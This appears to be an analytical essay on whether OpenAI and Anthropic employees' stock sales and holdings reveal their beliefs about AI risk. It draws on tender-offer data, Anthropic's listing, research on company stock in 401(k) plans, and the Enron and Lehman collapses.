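| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $500 billion | $6.6 billion sold, of $10.3 billion authorised |
| OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | About $7 billion sold |
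| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | Up to $2 million per person |
| Anthropic, completed April 2026 | Outside investors | $350 billion | Less than the $6 billion that buyers had ready |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The public | $1.5 trillion | Up to 10% of each employee's locked-up shares at first |

In the first of these, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered OpenAI's current and former staff $210 a share, and press reports at the time said that only grants at least two years old qualified. The October 2025 sale was far larger and is more informative because the number of sellers is known. It valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to Outlook Business and news coverage when the sale closed. Reports disagree about the valuation, but the $852 billion figure dates from 2026.

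More than 600 current and former employees sold stock in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, or about $2.25 billion of the $6.6 billion total. The others, roughly 525 or more people, sold the remaining $4.35 billion, an average of roughly $8 million each.

The average seller in the larger group sold well below the cap, so something else limited most of these sales. Some people presumably decided that $8 million was enough, and others may have had no more stock that met the two-year rule. Telling them apart would require knowing how much each person was eligible to sell.

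The cap limited how much the 75 could sell, so their sales don't show how much more they would have sold without it. Some of them may have wanted to sell more even though $3.7 billion of the sales OpenAI had authorised, about a third of the total, never took place. If each of the 75 had been allowed to sell another $49 million, and had wanted to, they alone would have used up that amount.

The number of sellers also suggests that selling was the normal choice. OpenAI had only about 770 employees in November 2023, and people who joined after that couldn't yet have held stock for two years. Former employees also qualified, but unless they made the pool much larger than 770, most people who were allowed to sell did sell something. Someone whose entire fortune is in one private company has an excellent reason to take $8 million out of it even if they think AI is perfectly safe, so selling doesn't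 show that they were frightened.

In 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of its own stock. The total alone is hard to interpret because a company buying its own shares also decides how much it can afford to buy. OpenAI's staff will probably need more such sales because the company has not yet gone public. In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that investors now expected it to list the following year.

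Anthropic began on a smaller scale with a buyback in 2025, in which people with at least two years at the company could reportedly sell up to 20% of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion, the same as the March 2025 funding round, in which investors paid $56.09 a share by Forge's figures. Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so that price is equivalent to $5.61 today. If the buyback used the same pre-split price, an employee who sold the full $2 million gave up shares worth about $29.6 million at the listing.

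### Why buyers wanted more stock than Anthropic's staff would sell

The tender offer Anthropic completed in April 2026 is the main source of the claim that unsold stock shows confidence. Investors were ready to buy as much as $6 billion of stock, but employees offered less. According to SightsIn Plus, some investors could spend only a fraction of the money they had set aside because employees were unwilling to sell.

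Even if this is correct, an employee can be confident in the share price and still fear extinction. The shortfall would be evidence that employees weren't worried about extinction only if worried employees had been noticeably more willing than their colleagues to sell at that price.

When the sale opened in February, TechBriefly (2026) reported that it would probably total $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on how many eligible employees took part. No fixed group of sellers had agreed to meet a $6 billion target, and sales of $5 billion would have left buyers $1 billion short while still falling within the expected range.

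Staff had a good financial reason to wait to sell. The price dated from Anthropic's February fundraising, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported before the sale began that the tender would use the same valuation. By April the price was two months old, and Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. People had also been talking about a stock market listing since December 2025. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic's Tender Offer Falls Short Of Its Estimated $6 Billion* (2026) offers the rival explanation that the price looked like a discount to what holders expected to get later.

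Tax may also have made employees reluctant to sell. Those who had exercised options during the previous year could lower the tax rate on their gains by waiting, and they expected a listing to give them another chance to sell. But tax can't easily explain why someone who had owned shares for three years kept them, so it probably accounts for less of the shortfall than the expected price does.

Limits on individual sales could also have contributed to the shortage of stock. A company normally cuts everyone back in proportion when staff offer more stock than buyers want, so those cutbacks can't explain a general shortage. But a cap on each person can leave buyers with less stock than they want while the largest holders still want to sell, as OpenAI's 2025 sale shows. The eligibility rule had a similar effect because it excluded everyone who had joined in the previous year.

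The expected listing is the best of these explanations because it explains both why employees refused to sell and why they refused when they did. If it is right, staff would have sold more at a higher price, which doesn't follow if they kept their shares because they didn't fear a catastrophe. Neither company has published individual sales that would show whether worried employees behaved differently from the rest.

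### What holding from April to November earned

Anyone who declined to sell in April did very well. Calculating their gains takes some care because newspaper valuations aren't all based on the same set of shares.

The tender's $350 billion valuation was pre-money, so it excluded the $30 billion that investors put in during the February round. With that money included, the valuation was $380 billion at the same price per share. Forge lists that price as $259.14, or $25.91 after the ten-for-one split. If the tender used the round's price, as the matching valuations suggest, a share that an employee could have sold for $25.91 in April was worth $83 at the listing, 3.2 times as much.

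Comparing total valuations gives different answers depending on which shares are counted. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.10 trillion by Bercea's calculation, counting only the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering. It was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts options, RSUs and other promised shares, for a total of 18.14 billion. Its value therefore appears to have risen to either 3.1 or 4.3 times the earlier $350 billion valuation.

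The February valuation appears to be diluted, because dividing $380 billion by $25.91 a share gives about 14.7 billion shares, more than were outstanding even after Anthropic had issued many new ones in November. On a diluted basis, the company's value rose nearly fourfold, from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, but it also had about 24% more shares by then. A share held throughout that period was therefore worth 3.2 times as much at the end.

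The same problem affects the reported fall in Anthropic's value from about $1.76 trillion on the first day to nearer $1 trillion by 28 November. The first figure is fully diluted. At the 24 November closing price of $81.91, the company was worth about $1.49 trillion fully diluted and $1.08 trillion counting only outstanding shares. Unless the price then fell by a third within days, most of the apparent loss came from changing the share count, and the staff's equity was worth much closer to $230 billion than to $155 billion.

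The shares employees kept also rose in value quickly. In late May, less than two months after the tender, new investors paid $589.01 a share before the split, about 2.3 times the February price.

Suppose an employee had known in April that the stock would reach $83 in November if nothing went wrong, and cared only about the average outcome. She should have sold only if she thought there was more than a 69% chance that the shares would become worthless first. Nobody knew the listing price in April, but to justify selling, even an employee who expected the price merely to double would have needed to think the shares were more likely than not to become worthless before November. Hardly anyone who is worried about AI believes that. Evan Hubinger, for comparison, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at somewhat above 10%.

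A risk-averse employee would have sold some stock at a lower risk of catastrophe than this. But even her decision would normally depend more on ordinary views about the share price than on whether she put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 20%.

### Sales since the listing

On the day of the listing, Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares at once. The prospectus released further shares in stages, for all locked-up holders together:

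| Release | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 (employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders) | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| After the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| After the results for early 2027, or by 17 May at the latest | 3.0 billion |
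| In further stages, ending by 18 November 2027 | The rest, including most of the founders' shares |

According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), the December release lets larger holders begin selling 1.8% of their shares, while ordinary employees must wait for their next 35% until the company publishes its 2026 results.

The first release was small for each person, but it totaled 315 million shares. At $83 each, they were worth about $26 billion, more than four times what buyers had ready in April. It isn't known how many of those shares staff sold. Traders exchanged 857 million shares on the first day, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that this volume doesn't show how many came from insiders. The banks' clients, who had received shares at $83, could sell them on the same day.

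Even a complete list of first-day sellers would be hard to interpret, because an employee with no fear of AI could have seen that a 34% jump over the IPO price was a good moment to sell. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first public trade was at $111.50 and that the price closed at just over $97. Five days after the listing it was below $83, so employees who sold at the opening did better than those who waited.

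Directors' and top executives' trades are easier to follow than ordinary employees' because they must be reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Novaknown found that none of Anthropic's eight directors and top executives had reported a sale on the open market by 26 November. Dario and Daniela Amodei couldn't yet sell there because of the founders' lock-up.

The only reported purchase was by Chris Liddell, a director, who bought 60,240 shares at the offer price of $83, for about $5 million. Unlike an employee who receives a grant, he chose to buy his shares. But the purchase is a weaker signal than it looks, because futures contracts tied to the stock already implied a 25% gain before trading opened. Buying at the offer price was therefore attractive even to someone with no view about the company's next ten years.

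The seven founders could sell some of their stock in the offering itself, and each sold 3,378,378 shares to the banks at $83, for about $280 million. Anthropic had announced the combined number of shares on 10 November in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), when it expected a price between $70 and $78. At the midpoint of $74, each founder's shares would have sold for almost exactly $250 million. The founders therefore seem to have chosen a round sum in advance and received more because demand raised the price.

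Since all seven sold the same number of shares, the sale can't show whether some are more worried than others. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his holding. In the earlier example based on Merton's model, even an unworried employee sold 2% a year. But hardly anyone spends in proportion to a fortune as large as the founders', and the founders have also pledged to give most of their equity away. A founder who thinks AI is safe might sell 1.4%, and so might one who fears it but has no use for another billion dollars in cash.

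## Why employees keep large amounts of their employer's stock

Millions of Americans have kept their employer's stock in their retirement accounts, often when they were free to sell it, and economists have studied their decisions for decades. These employees' reasons for keeping the stock help us judge what an AI researcher's unsold shares could mean.

*Are Empowerment and Education Enough?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2005) cites an estimate that in 1998 company stock made up half the assets of the US retirement plans that offered it. Under standard investment theory, employees should own very little of this stock, because if the company fails they may lose their jobs and their savings at the same time. Employers were responsible for some of these holdings, but many employees wanted the stock. Motorola once limited it to 25% of each employee's contributions, and dropped the limit after staff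 complained, according to *Performance and Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Sengmueller, 2004).

### How company stock enters a retirement plan

The usual US retirement plan is the 401(k). An employee pays part of her salary into it before tax and chooses investments from her employer's menu. Many employers add a matching contribution. Company stock can enter the account if the employee picks it from the menu or the employer pays the match in stock.

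Suppose an employee earns $100,000 and contributes 6% of it to her retirement plan, and her employer adds half as much in its own stock. She puts a fifth of her $6,000 into company stock, which is $1,200, and the match adds another $3,000. Company stock is then $4,200 of the year's $9,000, or 47%, although she chose it for only 20% of her own money. Real plans show a similar gap. Choi and colleagues cite 53% company stock in plans that paid the match in it, and 22% in plans that offered company stock but didn't use it for the match.

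Federal law stops a traditional pension fund, which promises retired staff a fixed income, from holding more than 10% of its assets in the employer's stock. Congress didn't apply that cap to 401(k) plans when it authorised them in 1978, because it didn't expect them to replace traditional pensions. Employers that matched staff contributions with company stock could also stop staff from selling that stock for decades. Under one common arrangement, a company only had to let people with ten years' service diversify a quarter of their stock at 55 and half at 60. A 2006 law gave employees of listed companies the right to sell matched stock after three years' service, though in 2001 two-thirds of the plans that matched in stock already let staff sell it immediately.

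### What it costs to hold one stock

A single company's shares can collapse for reasons that hardly affect the rest of the market, such as a failed product or a fraud. Investors can avoid most of this risk by owning many companies, so they don't earn a higher expected return for bearing it. Meulbroek (2005), in *Company Stock in Pension Plans*, calculated what this risk costs employees by comparing their savings with a diversified portfolio of equal risk, which would have a higher expected return. By this measure, employees with a quarter of their assets in company stock sacrificed 42% of that stock's market value.

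An employee with $400,000 in savings, $100,000 of it in company stock, would therefore be just as well off if she replaced the stock with $58,000 in a diversified fund. Holding the stock costs her the other $42,000, or 10.5% of her savings. This loss won't appear on any account statement, but it is equivalent to paying an annual fee of about 1.1% of her total savings for ten years.

AI lab employees often have much more than a quarter of their wealth in one company. Choi and colleagues cite several estimates that a single-stock portfolio is worth less than half as much to its owner as a diversified portfolio with the same market value. By those estimates, if the average Anthropic employee's $44 million stake were her entire wealth, it would be worth less to her than $22 million spread across the market.

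These estimates assume that the stock's expected return is no higher than the market's normal return. An employee who expects her shares to triple would accept the lost diversification. If people weighed this tradeoff carefully, a large voluntary holding would be good evidence that they were optimistic about the share price, but the research on retirement plans suggests that most people don't weigh it carefully.

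### Buying after the price has gone up

Employees tend to buy more company stock after it has done well. The economist Shlomo Benartzi showed this in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), using data from about half of the companies in the S&P 500. Employees put about 10% of their own retirement contributions into company stock where it had performed worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% where it had performed best. The share they put in didn't predict later returns, so Benartzi concluded that they were assuming, without good reason, that past gains would continue.

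Huberman and Sengmueller re-examined the question with 153 plans at large US companies in the 1990s. They tracked each plan over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a strong culture of share ownership. After a year in which the stock returned 22 percentage points more than usual, staff put an extra 1.8 percentage points of their new contributions into it. The average is small because most staff didn't change their choices. The estimates imply that 64% made no change each year, in which case the rest raised the share of their contributions going to company stock by about 5 percentage points.

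Only the last three years or so of returns affected employees' choices. Benartzi's data probably seemed to show that employees respond to ten years of returns because people rarely update their choices. Someone who last changed her contributions nine years ago is still following a choice based on the stock's returns just before then, so very old returns look important in a snapshot of the whole workforce.

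Employees put a larger share of their new contributions into company stock after gains, but did not clearly reduce that share after losses. A 20% gain raised it by more than 2 percentage points.

Huberman and Sengmueller found no sign that knowledge of the company's future explains this pattern. When staff put 10 percentage points more of their contributions into company stock, the stock's return over the next year was almost exactly the same, and the estimate is precise enough that a difference of much more than one percentage point is unlikely. David Blanchett of the research firm Morningstar found that companies with a lot of their own stock in their plans later did worse. The National Center for Employee Ownership's *Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans Associated with Poorer Company Performance* reports that a portfolio with half its money in employer stock lagged by 3.75% a year on average,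 although the result fell slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Averages for whole plans could hide a few well-informed people, and some studies find that employees' individual trades do predict returns.

Most of this evidence concerns where employees put new money. An AI researcher has to decide what to do with shares she already owns, and the evidence on that decision conflicts. Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick (2004), in *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock*, followed 94,191 plan members and confirmed that high returns attracted new contributions, but found that they also led people to move some of their existing company stock into other investments. Huberman and Sengmueller, who used yearly totals for whole plans, instead found that money moved into company stock after good years. A rising price may therefore lead some employees to sell shares,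 even if it makes their colleagues more enthusiastic about the stock.

### Taking the employer's choices as advice

Employees who receive company stock as a match seem to buy more of it themselves, although they could balance their savings by buying less. Choi and colleagues report that people who had to keep their matched stock put 33% of their own contributions into company stock. Where no such rule applied, company stock made up only 22% of the whole account. Benartzi explains that employees treat a match in stock as the company's recommendation to invest in its shares.

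Liang and Weisbenner's *Investor Behavior and the Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2002) studied nearly 1,000 companies from 1991 to 2000 and found that employees put almost 20% of their own contributions into company stock. They didn't reduce this share when the employer also matched in stock. The number of investment options in the plan had a large effect on the share, and the data were consistent with people dividing their money equally among the options. Under that rule, company stock would get 20% of contributions in a plan with five options and 10% in a plan with ten, even if employees' opinions of the company were the same.

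A simpler explanation than endorsement is that people ignore the match altogether. Choi, Laibson and Madrian later studied a large firm that changed its matching rules in March 2003, and found that employees chose investments for one account without considering what was in the other. That would explain why people don't offset a match in stock, but not why they would buy more because of it. Companies that match in stock may also have employees who like the stock for other reasons, so the gap between 33% and 22% may not be due entirely to employees following their employer's apparent advice.

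Many employees also misjudge the risk. Benartzi, Richard Thaler, Stephen Utkus and Cass Sunstein surveyed plan members for a 2007 paper, and Choi and colleagues summarise the answers from an earlier version. Only 33% thought their employer's stock was riskier than a diversified stock fund, while 39% thought it was equally risky and 25% thought it was safer. One in five said they would rather have $1,000 in company stock that they couldn't sell until age 50 than $1,000 to invest however they liked. That choice is hard to justify even for someone who wants the stock, because she could buy it with the unrestricted $1,000.

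### Doing nothing

Being allowed to sell often makes little difference to how much company stock employees keep. Choi and colleagues studied five companies that matched employees' retirement contributions with company stock. Employees gained the right to sell this stock when they reached a certain age or length of service, or when the company relaxed its rules. One company with about 40,000 employees removed all its restrictions in early 2002. Almost two years later, 84% of the money in its matching accounts was still in company stock. At another, employees aged 45 to 50 gained the right to sell a quarter of their matched stock. After eighteen months, they had sold less than a third of what the new rule allowed.

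These companies kept making matching contributions in stock, so an employee who wanted none of it had to keep selling. Employees therefore look somewhat more passive in these figures than they would if a single decision to sell had been enough. But those who could sell all their stock in a few minutes, at no cost, mostly kept it.

Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out much of its employees' retirement savings and showed the danger of holding an employer's stock. Over six months, the *New York Times* alone ran 1,364 stories that mentioned Enron. Choi and colleagues used daily trading records from large 401(k) plans to see whether employees at other companies sold more of their own employer's stock when newspapers and television carried more stories about Enron and two other bankrupt companies, WorldCom and Global Crossing. They estimated that the news reduced the share of assets held in company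 stock, which had been 36%, by at most about 2 percentage points.

They also compared employees of the same companies inside and outside Texas, where Enron had its headquarters. Texans were more likely to know someone who had lost their savings, but those who joined their employer's plan after Enron collapsed chose about as much company stock as new members elsewhere. The same was true in Houston, at the one company with enough staff there to check.

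Education doesn't seem to prevent this passivity. Huberman and Sengmueller cite research on members of TIAA-CREF, a retirement provider used mainly by university staff. Over nine years, more than half never changed how they divided their new contributions, and 82% made no net transfer into or out of stocks. These people weren't deciding about company stock, but the finding suggests that even people with doctorates may not have recently reconsidered every investment they own.

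### Loyalty

Some employees hold company stock because they feel attached to the company. Cohen (2009), in *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice*, tested this by comparing stand-alone firms, which have one main business, with conglomerates, which own many. An employee of a stand-alone firm can invest directly in the business she works for, while someone doing the same job at a conglomerate can only buy stock in the whole group, including divisions she may know nothing about. If employees are loyal mostly to their own part of the business, those at conglomerates should buy less company stock.

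Employees of stand-alone firms invested 10 percentage points more in company stock than conglomerate employees did. That was 75% more, which implies about 23% against 13%. Employees concerned about risk would be expected to do the reverse, since a conglomerate's stock is already somewhat diversified. Choi and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, add that the average employee's holding rose when a conglomerate spun off a division as a separate company and fell after a merger. These changes are better evidence than the comparison between firms, because they are less likely to result from different kinds of people working at the two kinds of firm.

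Confidence, as well as loyalty, could explain the gap. An employee at a stand-alone firm learns more from her daily work about what the stock is worth, so she might reasonably feel more confident about owning it. Cohen found no evidence that employees knew more than other investors about future returns, but they may still have thought they did. Misplaced confidence is hard to distinguish from loyalty in the data.

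### The decline of company stock in retirement plans

Company stock now makes up a much smaller share of 401(k) plans. NCEO's *Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans Drops* reports that it fell from 19% of allocations in 1996 to 15% in 2004, based on a survey that covered 16.3 million people by 2004. In later editions of the survey, which the Employee Benefit Research Institute runs with the Investment Company Institute, the share was below 10% by the early 2010s. These figures include plans that don't offer company stock, so the share is higher in those that do.

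The decline in company stock began before Enron collapsed in 2001. In the large-company plans that Huberman and Sengmueller studied, company stock's share of employees' new contributions fell from 30% in 1993 to 25% in 1998. This early decline and the weak response to the Enron news suggest that changes in what employers offered and allowed may have contributed more to the decline than any new fear among employees. Large holdings were common when plans made them easy and became rarer as plans changed, as one would expect if most employees never had a strong opinion about the stock.

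### Which explanations apply to AI researchers

Passivity makes holding weaker evidence of belief, even if beliefs strongly influence the people who make a decision. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 employees would leave their stock alone whatever they thought of AI. Of the other 20, 12 would sell if they were all worried about catastrophe, and 8 would sell if none of them were. Then 88% of worried employees hold and 92% of unworried ones do, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that an employee was worried should lower it to 49% after seeing her hold. If she sold, the observer should raise it to 60%, because a sale at least shows that she made a decision.

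AI lab employees are probably less passive than the average member of a retirement plan. Their shares can be worth millions, which makes financial advice worthwhile. When OpenAI let staff sell in October 2025, most of those eligible seem to have sold some shares. In the retirement data, wealthier employees sold slightly more readily at some companies but not at others, so wealth doesn't reliably overcome inertia. A tender offer also has a deadline, which forces people to think about selling more than an open-ended right does. Anthropic's staff may become more passive once they can sell on many days of the year, unless the company requires preset trading plans, under which an employee who did nothing would keep selling.

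The tendency to extrapolate from past gains is probably stronger at the labs. An Anthropic share that an employee could have sold in April 2026 was worth about 3.2 times as much in November, and the retirement studies found that gains of around 20% were enough to attract more money. But an AI researcher who expects the price to keep rising may have better reasons than its past performance, including the company's revenue growth and her own view of how fast AI will improve. Outsiders can't easily tell this reasoning from trend-following, and neither requires her to think that AI is safe.

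The menu effects have little relevance to the labs, because staff receive most of their equity as pay rather than choosing it from a list of funds. Granting equity is normal for technology companies, so a generous grant shouldn't do much to convince employees that management expects the price to rise. People who work with statistics every day are also less likely to believe that one stock is safer than a portfolio of hundreds, though they might still overestimate how well they understand their own company.

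Employees are often warned that they could lose their job and their savings together if their employer fails, but this is also less of a worry for a researcher whose skills are in demand. If only her own lab failed, she could probably find another well-paid job within weeks. She would be much more exposed if the whole industry collapsed, which is closer to what someone who fears a major AI accident should expect.

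Loyalty is probably strong at the labs, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI, which resemble Cohen's stand-alone firms. Google DeepMind is more like a division of a conglomerate, so its staff may feel less attached to Alphabet's stock. At Anthropic, loyalty could even make holding stock a sign of worry about AI rather than calm. Many people joined because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted a careful company to build it, so the employees most attached to the company, and slowest to sell, may also be among the most afraid of the technology. Nobody has tested this by comparing lab employees' views on AI with their holdings.

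## Enron and Lehman Brothers: what staff kept and what executives sold

The collapses of Enron in 2001 and Lehman Brothers in 2008 are good tests of whether people's holdings reflect what they know. Both companies' shares became almost worthless while cash kept its value, so anyone who saw the collapse coming had an obvious reason to sell. People who expect extinction have no such reason, because cash would be worthless too. If insiders' holdings were a poor guide to their knowledge in these two cases, holdings should be an even poorer guide to people's beliefs about extinction.

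### What Enron's staff held

Enron was a Houston energy company that had grown mostly by trading gas and electricity. Its shares traded for more than $80 in January 2001. On 2 December it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in history, and the next day its shares closed at 40 cents.

*The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2002) reports that Enron stock made up 62% of the assets in the company's 401(k) plan at the end of 2000. The plan held $2.1 billion for about 20,800 people, according to Labor Department figures in PLANSPONSOR's *DoL Inquiry Focuses on Participant Trading Blackout*. About 7,600 people also had about $1 billion in a separate stock ownership plan, which held almost nothing but Enron shares. The Labor Department sued Enron and the people responsible for the plans. Its *Complaint for ERISA Violations* values the two plans' Enron stock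 at more than $2.1 billion at the start of 2001 and little more than $10 million at the end of the year.

Enron matched employees' 401(k) contributions with its own stock, which employees couldn't sell until they turned 50. They could move the rest of their savings among 20 investment options on any trading day. Purcell reports that Enron estimated employees had bought 89% of the plan's Enron stock themselves. But the company's benefits manager, Mikie Rath, told a House committee that about a third of it had come from the company, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Enron 401(k) Investigation Heats Up in House*.

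Both figures are estimates, but by either one, employees had chosen most of the Enron stock in their 401(k) accounts. Their choices put 55% of the plan's assets into Enron by the first estimate and 41% by the second. If the stock ownership plan is included, they had chosen at most about half of the $2.1 billion.

A few of the employees who held Enron stock had originally chosen a much safer investment. When Enron took over Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, in 1997, the utility shares in its employees' accounts automatically became Enron shares. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing published as *Retirement Insecurity* (2002), William Miller, an official of the utility workers' union, complained that nobody had told his members they now owned "a dramatically different type of investment".

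### Why the staff were still holding

Enron's share price fell for most of 2001, and as early as March *Fortune* asked whether the company was overpriced. But its staff don't seem to have sold much. The two plans owned more than 25 million Enron shares at the start of the year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Secretary of Labor Chao’s Lawsuit Involving Enron Corporation Retirement Plans* (2003), and still owned about 25 million on 1 November, when the price was $11.99. Some people must have sold, but others and the company together bought roughly as many shares as those people sold. The rules on matched stock explain part of this, but not why people kept the shares they had chosen themselves.

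Enron's leaders had been telling staff to expect a recovery. At a staff meeting in February 2001, the new chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, said the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year. Skilling resigned on 14 August. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, took over and told staff that day that he had "never felt better about the prospects for the company". On 26 September, with the price around $27, Lay called the stock an incredible bargain. Three weeks later Enron reported a quarterly loss of $618 million and cut the stated value of its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

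Tom Padgett, who had worked for Enron and its predecessors for about 30 years, lost just over $600,000 in his 401(k) account. He told the House committee that Enron's matching contributions and its talk of a $120 share price had encouraged him to invest heavily in the stock. He said workers like him were loyal, but that "good investment decisions require honest information".

Padgett's holdings fairly reflected his belief that Enron was a sound and growing company, but he was badly wrong about its condition. People who cite AI researchers' stock as a reason not to worry about AI sometimes confuse what the researchers believe with whether AI is safe. Even if the stock proved that the researchers felt safe, they could be as wrong as Padgett was. The comparison is imperfect, because Enron's leaders hid the company's problems from their staff, while the heads of AI labs often talk publicly about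 the dangers of AI. But lab employees also depend on their managers for much of what they know about the business, and that may influence whether they sell.

### The freeze on trading

Many employees blamed their losses on a freeze on the 401(k) plan in 2001. Enron was replacing the plan's record keeper, and members couldn't move money between investments from the close of trading on 26 October until 13 November. During those weeks Enron's stock fell from $15.40 to $9.24. The U.S. Department of Labor calculated that this cost plan members more than $150 million.

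Enron could have delayed the change. On 25 October its staff phoned the outgoing record-keeper, which offered to carry on until the following March, but Enron decided the same day to go ahead. Rath told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that it wasn't feasible to notify more than 20,000 people in time.

However, the freeze came too late to explain most of the losses. Enron's shares fell from $79.86 on 2 January to 40 cents on 3 December, with 81% of that fall before the freeze began and only 8% during it. Miller testified that some Portland employees had been unable to trade since late September, when the price was $27.23. For them the freeze covered about 23% of the fall, so they too could have sold during most of the decline.

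The Labor Department also alleged that the committee in charge of the plans met five times between January and the end of October without discussing the plans' Enron stock. Its members had a legal duty to look after the money, so their inaction is more surprising than an electrician in Oregon seldom looking at his account. Settlements later recovered some of the losses. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Secretary of Labor Elaine L. Chao Announces Settlements* put the first sum at $66.5 million or more, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2006) announced another $134 million. Together they come to less than a tenth of what the plans' Enron stock had been worth.

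### What Enron's executives sold

Several executives sold a lot of Enron stock in 2001 while their employees kept theirs. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lou Pai, the former head of Enron's retail energy division, sold more than 900,000 shares in three weeks from 18 May, including shares from exercised options. The SEC accused him of trading on inside information. He agreed to pay $31.5 million without admitting or denying the accusation (SEC, 2008), so no court ruled on why he had sold.

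Prosecutors charged Skilling over ten stock sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Testimony Turns to Skilling’s Stock Trades* describes one of them, a sale of 500,000 shares for $15.5 million on 17 September 2001. US stock markets had just reopened after the 11 September attacks, and many shareholders with no inside knowledge also sold that day. The jury convicted Skilling of insider trading for this sale and acquitted him on the other nine counts. The Fifth Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction.

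That verdict is the closest any court came to deciding why an Enron executive sold. The jurors concluded that Skilling had traded on inside information, and not merely because the attacks had alarmed him like everyone else. The nine acquittals show that the prosecutors failed to prove their case on his other sales, not that those sales were innocent. Even with his emails, his colleagues' testimony and months in court, they could persuade the jury about just one sale in ten. An observer who knows only that an AI researcher sold shares has far less evidence of the motive.

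Lay's sales are harder to interpret. The SEC (2004) accused him of making more than $90 million from illegal sales in 2001. He had borrowed repeatedly from Enron and repaid the loans with about $70 million of its stock. He sold another $20 million on the open market under preset trading plans, which the SEC said he had amended while he had inside information. Executives could wait until the following year to report sales to their own company, so employees didn't learn about the $70 million until February 2002. In September 2001, Lay had told them he had recently bought shares, but he didn't mention that he had sold $20 million more than he had bought over the previous two months.

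Lay said he had needed the money to repay other lenders. Fox News reported from his trial that he had pledged Enron stock as security for $100 million in bank loans. When the stock price fell, the banks made margin calls, demanding that he repay some of the loans or pledge more assets, and he borrowed from Enron to pay them. According to the prosecutors' own records, he held 2.64 million shares in January and 2.76 million in October, although he had sold 1.77 million back to the company in between, so he must have acquired more shares than he sold.

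The Associated Press's *Records show Enron's ex-chief had faith in stock* adds details from financial records supplied by people sympathetic to Lay. Lay sold other investments before selling Enron shares, and used a $10 million incentive payment to reduce his debts. In July 2001 he stopped a programme of daily sales because he thought the price was too low. He still had 1.2 million shares as the price approached zero. The people who supplied the records had an interest in making him look sincere, but the prosecutors' figures also suggest that he wasn't trying to get rid of the stock.

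Prosecutors didn't charge Lay over his stock sales, so no jury had to decide whether he sold because of the margin calls or because of what he knew. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2006, but he died before sentencing and the judge vacated the conviction. He may well have known that Enron was in serious trouble, lied about it and still expected the company to survive. In that case, the shares he kept would show that he was optimistic about Enron's future, but not that he didn't know about its problems.

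The timing of Cindy Olson's sales matches what she knew even less closely. Olson ran Enron's human resources department and sat on the committee in charge of its retirement plans. She sold about $6.5 million of stock over three years, mostly in late 2000 and early 2001. She told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that a financial adviser had urged her to diversify because she was too emotionally attached to the stock, and that she was thinking of leaving after Skilling removed her from the executive committee.

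In August 2001, several months after Olson had sold millions of dollars of stock, Enron vice president Sherron Watkins showed her a memo warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". By her own account, Olson sold hardly any stock after that warning. She still had 3,000 shares in the stock ownership plan, worth about $120,000 at the time, and kept them until a few days before the bankruptcy, when she sold them at about $2 each.

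Olson was a defendant in Enron lawsuits when she gave this account, so she had reason to say that the early sales were innocent. Selling soon after reading the memo might also have exposed her to an insider trading charge. But if her account is true, an observer would have learned more about her state of mind from her adviser's opinions than from what she knew about Enron.

### Lehman's staff and their savings plan

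Lehman Brothers was a New York investment bank that had borrowed heavily to invest in mortgages and property. Its employees owned about 30% of the firm, by most press accounts, because Lehman paid part of their bonuses in stock that they had to hold for years. They therefore had no more choice about holding much of that stock than an Anthropic employee has about holding unvested RSUs.

Some employees also had Lehman stock in the firm's savings plan. After the bankruptcy they sued the plan's managers for continuing to buy and hold the stock. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not plausibly shown that the managers, using public information, should have recognised the danger when the market hadn't. The ruling concerned only the managers' legal duties, but the same reasoning applies to an ordinary employee, who may know a great deal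 about her own desk but no more than the public about whether the whole bank can pay its debts.

### Richard Fuld's unsold shares

Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, knew far more about the bank than an ordinary employee, and he still lost a fortune when it failed. In January 2008, Fuld and his family held 10.8 million shares, which would have been worth $931 million at the February 2007 peak of $85.80 a share. On the day of the bankruptcy, he sold almost 3 million of them for about 20 cents each.

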